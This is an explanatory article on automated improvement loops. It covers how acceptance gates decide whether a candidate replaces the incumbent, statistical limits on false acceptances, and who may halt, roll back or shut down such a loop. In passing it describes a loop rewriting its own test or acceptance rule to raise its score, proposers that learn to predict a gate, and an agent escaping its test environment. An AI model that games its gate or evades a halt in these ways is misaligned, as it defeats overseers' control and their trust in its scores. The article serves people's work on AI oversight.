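# Kill switches and no-op decisions: when to leave a system unchanged and who may stop an automated improvement loop

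## What an automated improvement loop is and where it can be stopped

In an automated improvement loop, software repeatedly proposes a change to a system, tests the changed version, and adopts or rejects the change, with little or no human involvement in each one. Companies run such loops on the code behind their websites and on the instructions for their customer-service chatbots. AI developers also use their existing models for a growing share of the work of building new ones.

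In an automated improvement loop, a no-op decision is a decision to reject a proposed change and leave the system as it is. The name comes from the computing term for an instruction that does nothing. A kill switch is a mechanism, prepared in advance, that quickly stops a running system or one of its functions. People use "stop" for both of these and for the options between them.

### One turn of the loop

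Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent, a language model that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and can pay refunds. The agent follows a page of written instructions, which a second model rewrites every night for 40 nights. The instructions in use are the incumbent, and the rewritten ones are the candidate. A test program runs the agent under each version on 200 sample tasks and counts how many it handles correctly. A rule or person, called the acceptance gate, then decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. If the gate accepts the candidate, the new instructions go live in the morning; otherwise, the incumbent stays in use. The next night's rewrite starts from whichever version is in use.

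Real systems come close to this invented example. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent and an optimising program that revises the agent's instructions, typically once a week. The program scores a population of candidate instructions on a test set, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by combining pairs of them and altering the result. The business rules are not part of the search, and a candidate that breaks one scores zero or is removed before selection.

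Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write the gate's effect as a single rule. Let Θₜ be the version in use after round t, and let Aₜ be 1 if the gate accepts the candidate and 0 if it refuses. Then

Θₜ = the candidate, if Aₜ = 1
Θₜ = Θₜ₋₁, if Aₜ = 0

Because round t + 1 starts from Θₜ, each decision also affects which candidates appear later. If the support agent adopts a bad paragraph on night 5, the rewrites of nights 6 to 40 build on a page that contains it, unless one of them removes it. The experiments of Gao and colleagues are close in size to the support-agent example, with 30 rounds and a pool of 200 validation tasks.

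Some parts of the system must be impossible for the loop to change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the test, the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate may rewrite. Without that protection, a candidate could raise its score by making the test easier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also bases its main distinction on what the loop can change. Bounded loops improve a system against a fixed external test, while open-ended loops also change the criteria or machinery of improvement.

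*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than leaving the program unchanged. The program must therefore skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Such proofs are hard to obtain for complex learning systems, so Wu and colleagues ask for statistical evidence instead.

### Four different acts

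| Act | What happens | What keeps running | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op decision | The gate refuses one candidate | The incumbent and the loop | Faults the incumbent already has; the cost of making and testing the candidate |
| Halt | The loop stops producing and adopting candidates | The incumbent, with every change adopted so far | Earlier mistakes of the gate |
| Rollback | An earlier version goes back into use | The service and, unless someone halts it too, the loop | What the withdrawn version did while in use |
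| Shutdown | The system stops serving users | Possibly the loop, which can go on making candidates | Past actions; the loss of service in the meantime |

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a plain example of the no-op decision. It describes a customer-service model at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Over five rounds, the team retrained the model on repaired versions of its own failures. A candidate replaces the deployed version only if it at least matches that version's combined score on a frozen test of 559 simulated cases, an online comparison confirms the result, and a person approves. Otherwise, the final branch of the algorithm keeps the deployed version.

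Keeping the old version can also do harm. In *Conveyor*, a paper on Meta's software release tool, Grubic, Wang and colleagues (2023) recall a widely publicised outage in 2014. Engineers had found the fault two months earlier and had already put the correction into the code repository, but the outage happened because nobody released a new version in those two months.

Halting a loop prevents further changes but leaves earlier ones in place. If the company in the example halts its loop on night 12, the agent goes on answering customers with the instructions adopted by then. If the revision of night 11 made the agent too generous with refunds, the halt prevents a worse revision on night 13, but the overly generous refunds continue until somebody restores the page from night 10. Rolling back without halting the loop is also a mistake, because the second model then starts from the restored page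 and may propose much the same change again. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, treats stopping a release before it reaches users and rolling back a change afterward as separate options.

Rollback speed depends on whether the operator has kept the old version ready to run. In one common release method, the new version runs on a second set of machines while the old one stands by, so engineers can send traffic back within moments. Meta does not keep a standby copy. Its largest service runs on more than half a million machines and gets a new version every three hours, and Grubic and colleagues estimate that a simple standby copy would need another 500,000 machines. Meta therefore overwrites the old version in place, one group of machines at a time, and checks the health of each group before continuing. Without a standby copy,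 the gradual release has to catch most faults while other machines are still running the old version. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends that rollback start automatically on conditions set in advance, such as a failed test.

Even an instant rollback restores only the software. The agent at Keeta can issue refunds and compensation, and restoring last week's model does not recover that money. Wu and colleagues add that a developer can often restore a saved copy of a model, but not the resources spent since, and perhaps not the opportunities that a different sequence of changes would have opened.

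Most people associate a kill switch with shutdown. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for policymakers amid several proposals to require such switches, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) stress that interventions can vary widely in size. An operator can block one internet address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader interventions also disrupt more unrelated activity. Blocking an account may be enough to stop an attacker who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may require several broad measures by different organisations at once.

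Narrow switches make stopping less disruptive. AWS recommends settings that turn off a single feature without rolling back the release that contained it. For the support agent, such a setting could remove the power to pay refunds and leave it answering questions. LinkedIn does something similar with its agent's reference material. When a search index becomes polluted and needs hours of rebuilding, operators redirect queries to content known to be safe, which Wang and colleagues say cuts recovery from hours to minutes. If the automated components fail completely, customers go to human staff. Without such a fallback, a manager considering a shutdown has to weigh the harm the agent is doing against leaving customers with no answer.

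### The loop at three scales

The support agent is an example of the smallest scale, at which the loop changes one agent's instructions. LinkedIn tested its self-revising agent against the hand-written one in a two-week experiment with randomly assigned users. The share of questions that customers resolved without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points, and request-routing accuracy rose by 30.6. The new agent also looked up information differently, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from the loop. The evidence on the revisions alone is thin. In one simulation, the best candidate's accuracy rose over two generations from 66.7% to 73.3%, or from 20 to 22 correct out of 30 test cases.

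A company can use the loop to release software, as Meta does with Conveyor, which manages more than 30,000 release pipelines. Among the pipelines for services that run in containers (self-contained software packages), 97% were fully automated when Grubic and colleagues wrote, with 55% releasing every code change as soon as it passed automated tests and 42% releasing on a fixed schedule. The proposers were still people, who wrote the changes, but the evaluation and the gate were automated. About 5.4% of releases failed, most of them in an early phase with little or no effect on users, and developers reverted or patched 0.92% of finished releases by hand. The gate's true error rate is at least 0.92%, because that figure counts only the faults that somebody noticed and thought worth correcting.

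At the largest scale, an AI developer is training its next model, and each test can be a training job. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a basic automated research loop in which an agent proposes a change to training code, runs the full job, and keeps the change if the measured result improves. Because full jobs are expensive, *Rehearse* adds a judge that ranks the proposals first and sends only the most promising one to training. Most refusals then happen before any test. They use almost no compute, but they also leave no measurement that could show a refused proposal was good.

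Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard for outsiders to tell how far the leading developers have closed this loop, because the only evidence is what the laboratories publish. They cite Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck. Their survey sorts loops by who validates a change. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a "human on the loop", automatic tests check the changes while people audit outcomes and control release. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. Nearly all the work they found belongs to the second group, where Jiang and colleagues also place the Keeta system, so in most documented loops a person still controls release, even where software does everything before it.

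### How a gate goes wrong

A gate can make two errors. It can adopt a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, which is a false acceptance, or reject one that is better, which is a missed improvement. "Better" here means higher true performance, averaged over all the tasks the system will face. True performance can't be observed directly, so the gate's decision is based on a score from a sample of tasks.

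Each of the support agent's 200 tasks counts for half a percentage point of its score. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a rewrite that changes nothing of substance will still outscore the current version on somewhat under half the nights. Gao and colleagues use the term "greedy" for a gate that adopts any higher-scoring candidate. If all 40 rewrites were worthless, a greedy gate would adopt nearly 20 of them. It would also adopt slightly harmful rewrites almost as often as worthless ones, and reject slightly helpful rewrites almost as often as worthless ones.

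Researchers count these errors differently, so their error rates are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues count even a candidate with exactly zero benefit as a false acceptance. Gao and colleagues set a tolerance, and their main definition counts only losses at least that large. The looser definition suits a company that wants to avoid large losses but can tolerate small ones, though small losses can add up over many rounds.

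A gate can easily avoid one kind of error if it ignores the other. Wu and colleagues point out that a gate that rejects every proposal never makes a false acceptance but also never gains anything. Accepting every proposal would ensure that no improvement is missed. Reducing both errors at once takes more or better evidence, and statistical gates are attempts to determine how much evidence is enough.

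More test cases help only if the test resembles real use. At Keeta, the first retrained version beat its predecessor on the combined offline score, 94.39 to 93.29. But it trailed GPT-5.4, the outside model it was meant to replace, by 8.02 points of customer satisfaction, up from 4.57 for the earlier version. Part of that increase may be noise because few customers leave ratings, and the last two versions matched GPT-5.4. Still, a gate based only on the offline score would have counted the first round as a clear success.

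### Questions to put to any arrangement

The first question is what evidence triggers a stop, such as a score below a set limit, a run of complaints, or a single extremely large refund. Unlike a trigger that depends on someone's judgement, one fixed in advance can work when that person is unavailable.

Stop authority is the recognised right of a person, body or automatic rule to order a halt or shutdown without first obtaining someone else's consent. It differs from the technical ability to carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has that ability the intervention owner, and note that it need not be the AI system's developer or owner. For example, a support manager may have the right to shut the agent down but lack the server password, so the stop is delayed until the manager finds an engineer. This is one reason to ask how long a stop takes to come into effect, from the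 first sign of trouble to the last affected customer.

A halt also needs rules for restarting. If the company halts its loop on night 12 and the scheduler starts the usual job at midnight on night 13, the halt has lasted a day. To prevent that, somebody must hold the right to restart the loop, and the loop must meet a set condition, called a resumption criterion, before it may run again.

Loops also differ in what happens if nobody decides in time. At Keeta, a candidate stays out of service until a human approves it, so the current version keeps running. In Meta's automated pipelines, a change that passes its tests is deployed unless something stops it. Meta also discourages leaving a busy service unchanged. Its owners receive a ticket if they have not updated it for 30 days, and the matter goes to their managers after 63 days.

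## How much evidence a change needs before it replaces the current version

An automatic gate needs a rule for how large a measured gain must be before it accepts a change. The greedy gate accepts any gain. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this gate as the usual choice for agents that rewrite their own instruction documents.

### What chance does to a greedy gate

Suppose one night's rewrite makes the support agent 1 percentage point worse, so that it would correctly handle 1 fewer of every 100 messages it could receive. Say the new and current versions get different results on 20% of the 200 test tasks, or about 40 tasks. On average, the new version solves two fewer tasks than the current one, but that difference has a standard deviation of about 6.3 tasks across samples of test tasks. The new version scores strictly higher about 35% of the time and ties about 6% of the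 time. If the higher score wins and a coin flip decides ties, the worse version would replace the better one on about 38% of such nights.

A rewrite that is truly 1 point better scores higher about 59% of the time. If 20 of the 40 rewrites are 1 point better and 20 are 1 point worse, a greedy gate adopts about 12 of the good ones and 7 of the bad ones. The agent ends roughly 5 points ahead of where it started, while a perfect gate would have gained 20. Greedy loops can therefore make real progress, but the rising score doesn't show that more than a third of the adopted changes did harm. If more than about 63% of the rewrites are harmful, the same gate makes the agent worse over time.

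Adding tasks to the test reduces the noise slowly, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Quadrupling the test from 200 to 800 tasks lowers the 35% to about 25%.

Choosing the best of several candidates makes it more likely that chance alone will replace the incumbent. Suppose the second model writes ten rewrites in a night, all exactly as good as the incumbent. Ties aside, each of the eleven versions has the same chance of scoring highest, so a greedy gate adopts a new version ten times out of eleven. The winner's measured score also overstates its true performance, because luck helped it win. Wang, Xia and colleagues call this effect the Optimizer's Curse, its established name.

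### Reusing the same test tasks

The company in the example has only 200 test tasks and reuses them every night. The second model receives the scores, and perhaps the failed conversations, and uses them to write the next page. By night 30 the page may contain a rule about parcels left with a neighbour because one of the 200 tasks involves one. Such a rule raises the score but helps hardly any real customers.

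This can happen even when competitors see only their scores. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions. A competitor who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and then submits the majority answer among them for each question. Each kept sheet matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, so the combined sheet scores about 65% on this test, but it would score 50% on new questions.

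Blum and Hardt studied this problem on the public scoreboards of machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often people could submit and how many digits of their score they saw, and it kept back part of the test data for the final ranking. A company can also keep back some tasks for an audit, but if it first uses them on night 40, all the gate's decisions will already have been based on the inflated score.

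Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only if the gain exceeds a margin. Let Rₜ be the error rate shown after submission t, R(fₜ) the measured error rate of the new submission, and η a step size fixed in advance. Then

Rₜ = R(fₜ), rounded to a multiple of η, if R(fₜ) < Rₜ₋₁ − η
Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ otherwise

When a submission falls short, its author gets the old score back and learns only that it fell short. In an improvement loop, this is equivalent to making a no-op decision without revealing the candidate's score.

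The proof limits how much a competitor can learn from the displayed number. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the number can improve only about 1/η times, and the record of k submissions consists mostly of "no change". Blum and Hardt show that about (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits can encode any such record. The record so far determines a given competitor's next submission, so the number of possible records limits the number of possible submissions. With enough test data, the measured scores of all possible submissions are simultaneously close to their true values.

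For n test tasks and k submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log k / n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than order (log k / n)^(1/2). The error of Kaggle's method grows with the square root of k.

To guarantee an error of at most 10 points over 40 rounds with 95% confidence, the Ladder's bound requires more than 30,000 tasks, whatever the step size. If the company had written all 40 versions before anyone saw a score, about 370 tasks would be enough. The larger figure allows for a proposer that exploits the feedback as well as possible, and ordinary proposers may overfit much less. On real submissions from one Kaggle competition, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting even under the old scoreboard.

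*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that a scoreboard needs something like the Ladder to stay accurate, and that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A loop with several proposers, each receiving its own feedback, is like a competitor with several accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a second method, Thresholdout, which limits how much an analyst can learn from the held-out data. For each question, the algorithm compares the averages on the training and held-out data. If they roughly agree, the analyst gets the training average and learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out average with random noise added, and the answer uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm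 stops answering. A loop that needed those answers to approve a change would then keep the current version until somebody supplied new data.

A company with a large pool of tasks can instead draw a fresh random sample from it for every test. Wu and colleagues prove that each test then stays valid even when some tasks repeat, as long as the candidate is frozen before the draw. The result applies to the average over that pool, so a proposer that slowly learns the pool can keep making real gains there that do little for customers outside it.

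### Comparing the two versions task by task

An overall score can hide what a rewrite breaks. If a candidate solves 24 tasks that the incumbent misses and fails 16 that the incumbent solves, the greedy gate's decision is based only on the net gain of 8 tasks, or 4 points.

SAGE counts both. It runs the two versions on the same tasks and records w wins, where only the candidate succeeds, and ℓ regressions, where only the incumbent does. Tasks on which they agree carry no information about which version is better. The gate then applies three conditions:

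- w − λℓ must be above zero, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one broken task.
- An exact one-sided test must find the wins too numerous to put down to chance, at a chosen level α.
- The share of previously solved tasks that the candidate breaks must not exceed a cap.

With λ = 1, the test treats each disputed task as a coin toss. Eight wins and no regressions would happen by chance once in 256 times. Five wins and three regressions, or better, would happen 36% of the time. For the support agent with 40 disputed tasks, a result at least as good as 24 wins to 16 has a 13% chance, so the change fails at the 5% level. Passing would take 26 wins to 14, a measured gain of 6 points. With λ = 2, even that result fails, because 14 regressions would require more than 28 wins.

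SAGE accepts a candidate only if the greedy gate would also have accepted it given the same incumbent. It makes fewer false acceptances but misses more improvements, and it rejects a candidate when the test is inconclusive.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also separate repairs from damage, but they calculate how much repair is needed to outweigh the damage. Let Z be the share of attempts in which the incumbent fails, and δ the average change the gate tolerates on tasks the incumbent now handles well. In the worst case, all of that change is loss, which lowers the overall score by (1 − Z)δ. Gains on failed tasks must therefore raise the overall score by more than (1 − Z)δ plus an allowance for measurement error.

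Suppose the support agent fails 30% of the time and the gate tolerates an average change of 4 points on the other 70% of tasks. The possible loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. To offset this, the candidate must improve the success rate on the failed tasks by more than 2.8 / 0.3 ≈ 9.3 points, before any allowance for error. The rule also gives a minimum gain for each adoption, and Cai and colleagues prove that these minimum gains add up over the run with high probability. As the agent improves, the requirement becomes harder to meet because fewer failures remain to repair, which bears on when to halt the loop.

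### A budget for the whole life of the loop

A test at the 5% significance level limits the chance of a false acceptance only for a single decision. If a loop proposes 40 worthless rewrites and the gate tests each at 5%, it accepts two of them on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is about 87% if the tests are independent.

Statistical Gödel Machines, the framework of Wu and colleagues, limit that second figure directly. Let sₖ be the incumbent at the k-th test, cₖ the candidate, and U a version's true average score on a declared distribution of tasks. The candidate's true gain is μₖ = U(cₖ) − U(sₖ). The null hypothesis, which is the claim the evidence must overturn, is

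Hₖ: μₖ ≤ 0

Before looking at any results, the gate sets a level αₖ, the highest probability with which it may accept the candidate if Hₖ is true. The levels come out of a statistical error budget δ, the total probability of false acceptance allowed over the life of the loop:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. With a budget δ of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K levels add up to δ × K/(K+1), which stays below δ however many tests the loop runs.

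The theorem states that the probability of ever adopting a candidate with no true gain is at most δ. For the proof, let Aₖ be the event that the gate accepts the k-th candidate. A false acceptance happens when Hₖ is true and Aₖ occurs. Given everything that happened before the test, the probability of this is at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of many events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

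P(any false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ Σ E[αₖ] ≤ δ

The tests don't have to be independent, which matters because each candidate grows out of earlier decisions. But each test must be valid given the history before it, so the company must freeze the candidate before drawing the test data. A failed test uses up its level just as a successful one does. A program that crashes and restarts must continue the old count, since otherwise every crash would reset the loop's budget.

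If these conditions hold and U stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change is a real gain and the agent's true score never falls. The theorem still allows the gate to reject every change.

Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for one simple test to accept a true gain μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

A paired test means running both versions on one task. For a true gain of 2 points, a total budget of 5%, the schedule above and an 80% chance of acceptance, the formula gives about 50,900 paired tests for the first attempt and about 81,700 for the tenth. At 200 tasks a night, the first attempt alone would take more than eight months.

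That formula assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it overstates how many tasks a better-fitted test needs. If the two versions disagree on only 20% of tasks, a standard approximation for paired comparisons gives about 3,900 and 8,600, which are still about 20 and 43 times the company's 200 tasks. Larger gains take far fewer tests to confirm, because the required number falls with the square of the gain. Under the original formula, a 10-point improvement needs about 2,000 paired tests at the first attempt.

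The evidence must also apply to what the company adopts. Suppose an AI developer's loop tries a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each training step changes a model, and the resulting model scores better. Testing that model on fresh examples can justify installing it. To justify using the lower rate in all future training, the developer must repeat the training several times under both settings and compare the runs, which takes far more computation.

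### Limiting the share of bad changes instead

Gao and colleagues object that a limit on any false acceptance makes a gate so cautious that it refuses useful changes too. Their framework, TRUST, limits the proportion of bad changes among those accepted. Let R be the number of candidates accepted in T rounds, and F the number of those that were worse than the incumbent they replaced by at least ε. The false evolution rate is

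FER = E[ F / max(R, 1) ]

where E stands for the average over many imagined runs of the same loop. The gate has to keep this rate at or below a chosen q. In their main experiments q was 30% and ε was 10 points.

The tolerated loss ε is a non-inferiority margin, and the null hypothesis in TRUST is that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by ε or more.

TRUST tests the null hypothesis that the candidate is unacceptable by placing imaginary bets against it. The gate starts with a capital of 1 and, before each task, stakes a fraction of it on the candidate doing better than the hypothesis allows. If the candidate is unacceptable, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected capital never rises above 1 and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. In general, a gate that accepts a candidate once the capital reaches 1/α has at most probability α of accepting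 an unacceptable one, even if it checks after every task and stops early. Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-value.

With a margin of 10 points and a stake of one fifth of the capital, a win for the candidate multiplies the capital by 1.244, a loss by 0.8, and a tie by 1.022. Ties count slightly in the candidate's favour because a version that was 10 points worse would do worse than a tie on average. If the support agent's candidate has 23 wins, 17 losses and 160 ties, the final capital is about 116, which is enough to pass at the 1% level. The same record fails SAGE's test at the 5% level, since 23 wins to 17 is well within the range of chance. The results differ because the record is good evidence against a 10-point loss but weak evidence of any gain.

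The spending rule makes later tests easier after each acceptance. Let Bₜ be the budget left before round t, ρₜ the fraction of it that the gate decides to spend, and Rₜ₋₁ the number of candidates accepted so far. Up to a fixed maximum, the level is

αₜ = ρₜ · Bₜ · (Rₜ₋₁ + 1)

and the charge to the budget is αₜ/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1). The division follows from the definition of the rate: if the gate has already accepted four candidates, a false fifth one adds at most one fifth to the bad share. With q = 30%, 30 rounds and equal spending, each round costs 1% of error. The level is 1% before the first acceptance, 2% after one and 5% after four, unless the maximum is lower. The capital needed to pass falls from 100 to 50 and then to 20.

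A language model may adjust ρₜ within set limits, giving more budget to candidates that look promising, but it must do so before the test. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly, though bad choices waste budget and lead to missed improvements.

TRUST's guarantee is weaker for reused test tasks. When a task has appeared before, TRUST makes the null hypothesis harder to reject by an amount the operator chooses. The proof assumes this amount is at least as large as the actual bias. Gao and colleagues say they cannot determine the right value from data, so the guarantee depends partly on the operator's guess.

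### "Any" or "how many"

If a loop's chance of making any false acceptance is limited to 5%, at least 95 of 100 such loops should finish without one. A 30% limit on the average share of accepted changes that are bad would allow three bad changes among ten accepted, and a single run can include more because the limit applies to the average. The two limits differ less when the proposals are bad. If every candidate is unacceptable, accepting even one makes the bad share 100%, so the limit on the share also keeps the chance of accepting any of them to 30%.

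The right limit depends on what a bad change can do before somebody reverses it. If a rewrite only makes answers slightly longer, it is sensible to limit the share of bad changes, since the good ones can make up for them. If a rewrite could lead the agent to refund every order, the company has reason to care about even the first false acceptance. Neither limit accounts for the size of the damage. Wu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't bound rare catastrophic losses, and TRUST counts a 10-point loss and a 60-point loss as one bad change each.

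### Small losses that add up

Under a margin of 10 points, a loop could accept ten changes that each lose 9 points. The agent would then be 90 points worse, but TRUST would count no false acceptances. Gao and colleagues' bound on the final gain accounts for such losses by subtracting, for each accepted change, any loss up to the margin ε. In their experiments, the accepted changes did far less harm than the margin permits, but that depended on which changes the proposer offered.

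A margin helps the gate recognise a candidate that is only slightly better than the incumbent, when almost all the evidence consists of ties and of wins and losses that nearly cancel. With a margin of zero, a tie leaves the capital unchanged, and the proof that the gate eventually recognises good candidates no longer works. A positive margin lets the gate confirm true improvements with less evidence, but for the same reason it also lets small losses through.

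Medical statisticians already knew this problem as "bio-creep". A new drug can win approval by being not much worse than the existing one, and it may then become the standard for the next drug. After several rounds, the newest approved drug may be hardly better than no treatment. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* whether bio-creep would also affect medical software that updates itself under a protocol the regulator approved in advance.

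In their model, an update is acceptable if it is better than a reference version on at least one measure and not worse by more than the margin on any other. One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked large vessels in brain scans. In the study behind its approval, it found 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. Suppose such a program is updated ten times, and each update lowers the share of blockages it finds by 1 percentage point but slightly raises the share of healthy scans it clears. With a margin of 2 points, every update is acceptable compared with the version before it. After the tenth update, the program misses the blockage in 23 of every 100 patients who have one, up from 13.

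Feng and colleagues also point out that a manufacturer can profit from changes that bring no benefit, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing. They therefore assume that the proposer may submit any update, including a harmful one. That assumption suits an automated loop, since a model told to produce a rewrite every night will produce one whether or not it has found an improvement.

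They first consider two simple policies. One compares each update with the currently approved version, which permits the decline just described. The other compares it with the original version. Apart from errors in the tests, this prevents a long slide below the starting point, but it doesn't protect later progress. If the program has improved from 87% to 95%, an update that lowers it to 86% still passes. Both policies also test every update at the same fixed level, so false approvals accumulate with the number of attempts. In simulations, both regularly led to bio-creep.

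The remedy is to compare each candidate with all previously approved versions, including the current one, and to have all the tests share one error budget. In the example with a 2-point margin, the first two updates pass, at 86% and 85%. The third, at 84%, fails because it is 3 points below the original. If the tests make no errors, the program never falls more than one margin below the best approved version.

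Feng and colleagues define two versions of the budget, one for the expected number of bad approvals and one for their proportion, much like the two limits in the later work on agents. All the tests use data collected after the manufacturer proposed the update, which avoids the problem of reused test tasks. But this means waiting for new patients and their confirmed diagnoses. For a cancer blood test discussed in the paper, the diagnosis can take up to 30 months.

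### When the budget runs low

Each unsuccessful test uses some of the error budget, so later tests have to meet stricter levels, and the gate may eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues identified this loss of power in their own method, although in their simulations the controlled policies still approved most beneficial updates.

Wu and colleagues used a simple model to calculate how quickly the chance of accepting a better candidate can fall over repeated attempts. Each observation has a 55% chance of favouring the candidate and a 45% chance of favouring the incumbent, and the gate may collect at most 512 observations. At a constant level of 5%, their test accepts the better candidate 28.7% of the time. Under the schedule δ/[k(k+1)], it does so 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt and 1.0% at the fortieth. The best possible test for this model would accept the candidate 73.3%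 of the time at the constant level, but under the schedule only 14.6% at the tenth attempt and 4.0% at the fortieth.

While a loop is in this state, the second model keeps writing candidates and the company keeps paying to test them, but the gate keeps the incumbent nearly every time. The effect on the agent is almost the same as if someone had ordered a halt. More test data per attempt would restore some of the power, as would screening out weak candidates on separate data before they use up any budget, though a crude screen also discards good ones. An operator may prefer to reset the budget, but Wu and colleagues warn that the original guarantee no longer holds after a reset. Two successive budgets of 5% allow a total false-acceptance probability of up to 10%, and an operator who resets whenever the gate becomes inconvenient has no limit on that total.

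The guarantees also depend on stable data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up on medical software, notes that the earlier protection against bio-creep holds only if the data come from the same distribution over the entire period. But patients, scanners and clinical practice change, as do a company's products and its customers' complaints. A version that passed in January may be worse than its predecessor by June. Cai and colleagues can extend their guarantee to changing data only by subtracting the total drift from the promised gain, so enough drift reduces the guaranteed gain to zero.

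Drift affects the current version too. If the support agent's company changes its returns policy, the agent's old instructions start producing wrong answers. A gate with little budget left may then block the rewrite that would correct them, because it requires as much evidence for an urgent repair as for any other change.

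## When to halt the whole loop

When a gate refuses a candidate, the incumbent stays in use and the next candidate goes to the same gate. That is a good response to a bad candidate, but it doesn't help if the gate is faulty, because a faulty gate may accept the next bad candidate. An operator has reason to halt the loop itself in any of these conditions:

- The loop has spent its statistical error budget, so the gate can't accept anything more without breaking its limit on false acceptances.
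- The test tasks no longer resemble what users ask for.
- The score no longer measures what the operator wants. If the support agent's test counts a conversation as handled once the customer stops writing, instructions that make customers give up will score well.
- The loop can change its own gate, meaning the test tasks, the scoring program or the acceptance rule.
- Users suffer harm that the score does not record, such as the agent telling one customer another customer's address.

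If the budget has run out, the operator only needs to halt the loop, because the current version passed a working gate and the company loses only future improvements. If the loop has altered its gate, every change accepted since then is suspect, so the operator also needs to roll back to a version from before the alteration.

### Running out of budget or of relevant tests

A gate can become unable to accept improvements before the budget runs out. Under Cai and colleagues' rule, this happens when too few failures remain to repair. Suppose the support agent's gate tolerates an average change of 4 points on tasks the agent now handles, and the error allowances add up to 2 points. The rule can't accept any candidate once the agent handles about 94% of tasks. The company can then halt the loop or change the rule. Cai and colleagues' second rule measures each candidate's actual losses instead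 of assuming the worst case, and it can confirm improvements after the first rule no longer can.

A loop that has adopted nothing for weeks may also have a weak proposer. If only 1 in 100 rewrites is good enough, a batch of 40 has a 33% chance of containing at least one. Cai and colleagues suggest running extra experiments on the proposer's output to estimate the share of good rewrites. If good rewrites are common but none pass, the gate needs more test data. If they are rare, more testing won't help, and the company should halt the loop until it has a better proposer.

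When users' requests change, the operator must estimate how much the test now differs from real use. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for trusting a candidate's higher score, including fresh paired tests and a separately justified allowance for the mismatch between test and use. If the allowance is 3 points, a candidate's gain must exceed the usual statistical margin by more than 3 points. Once the allowance exceeds the gains that candidates typically bring, the loop should stop until somebody collects new tasks.

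### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

More test data can't remove every error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the incumbent p and the candidate q as computer programs. The gate is a third program that reads both, always finishes, and outputs "accept" or "refuse". A program's true score J depends only on what it does when it runs, however long that takes. In the paper's simplest case, J is 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A perfect gate would accept q exactly when J(q) > J(p).

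Suppose such a gate exists, and let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The proposer submits a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate refuses q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so this is a false acceptance. If the gate refuses q, then q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. Either answer is wrong, so no perfect gate exists. This argument requires q to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that such programs exist.

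Moser and colleagues then close several apparent ways out:

- **A gate that uses chance.** No gate can keep its error probability at or below one third for every pair of programs. If one could, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin flips, take the more probable answer, and so be a perfect gate.
- **A secret gate.** Secrecy makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer that sees which candidates pass can also learn to predict the gate.
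- **A gate that only has to find one improvement.** The proposer can submit a list with one candidate that outputs 1 only if the gate does not pick it, and fill the rest with copies of the incumbent.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computer program, but that doesn't show that people judge candidates better than programs do.

The result is compatible with the statistical guarantees of Wu and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, because their gates limit false acceptances but allow missed improvements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes the same tradeoff, missing infinitely many real improvements because it requires proof.

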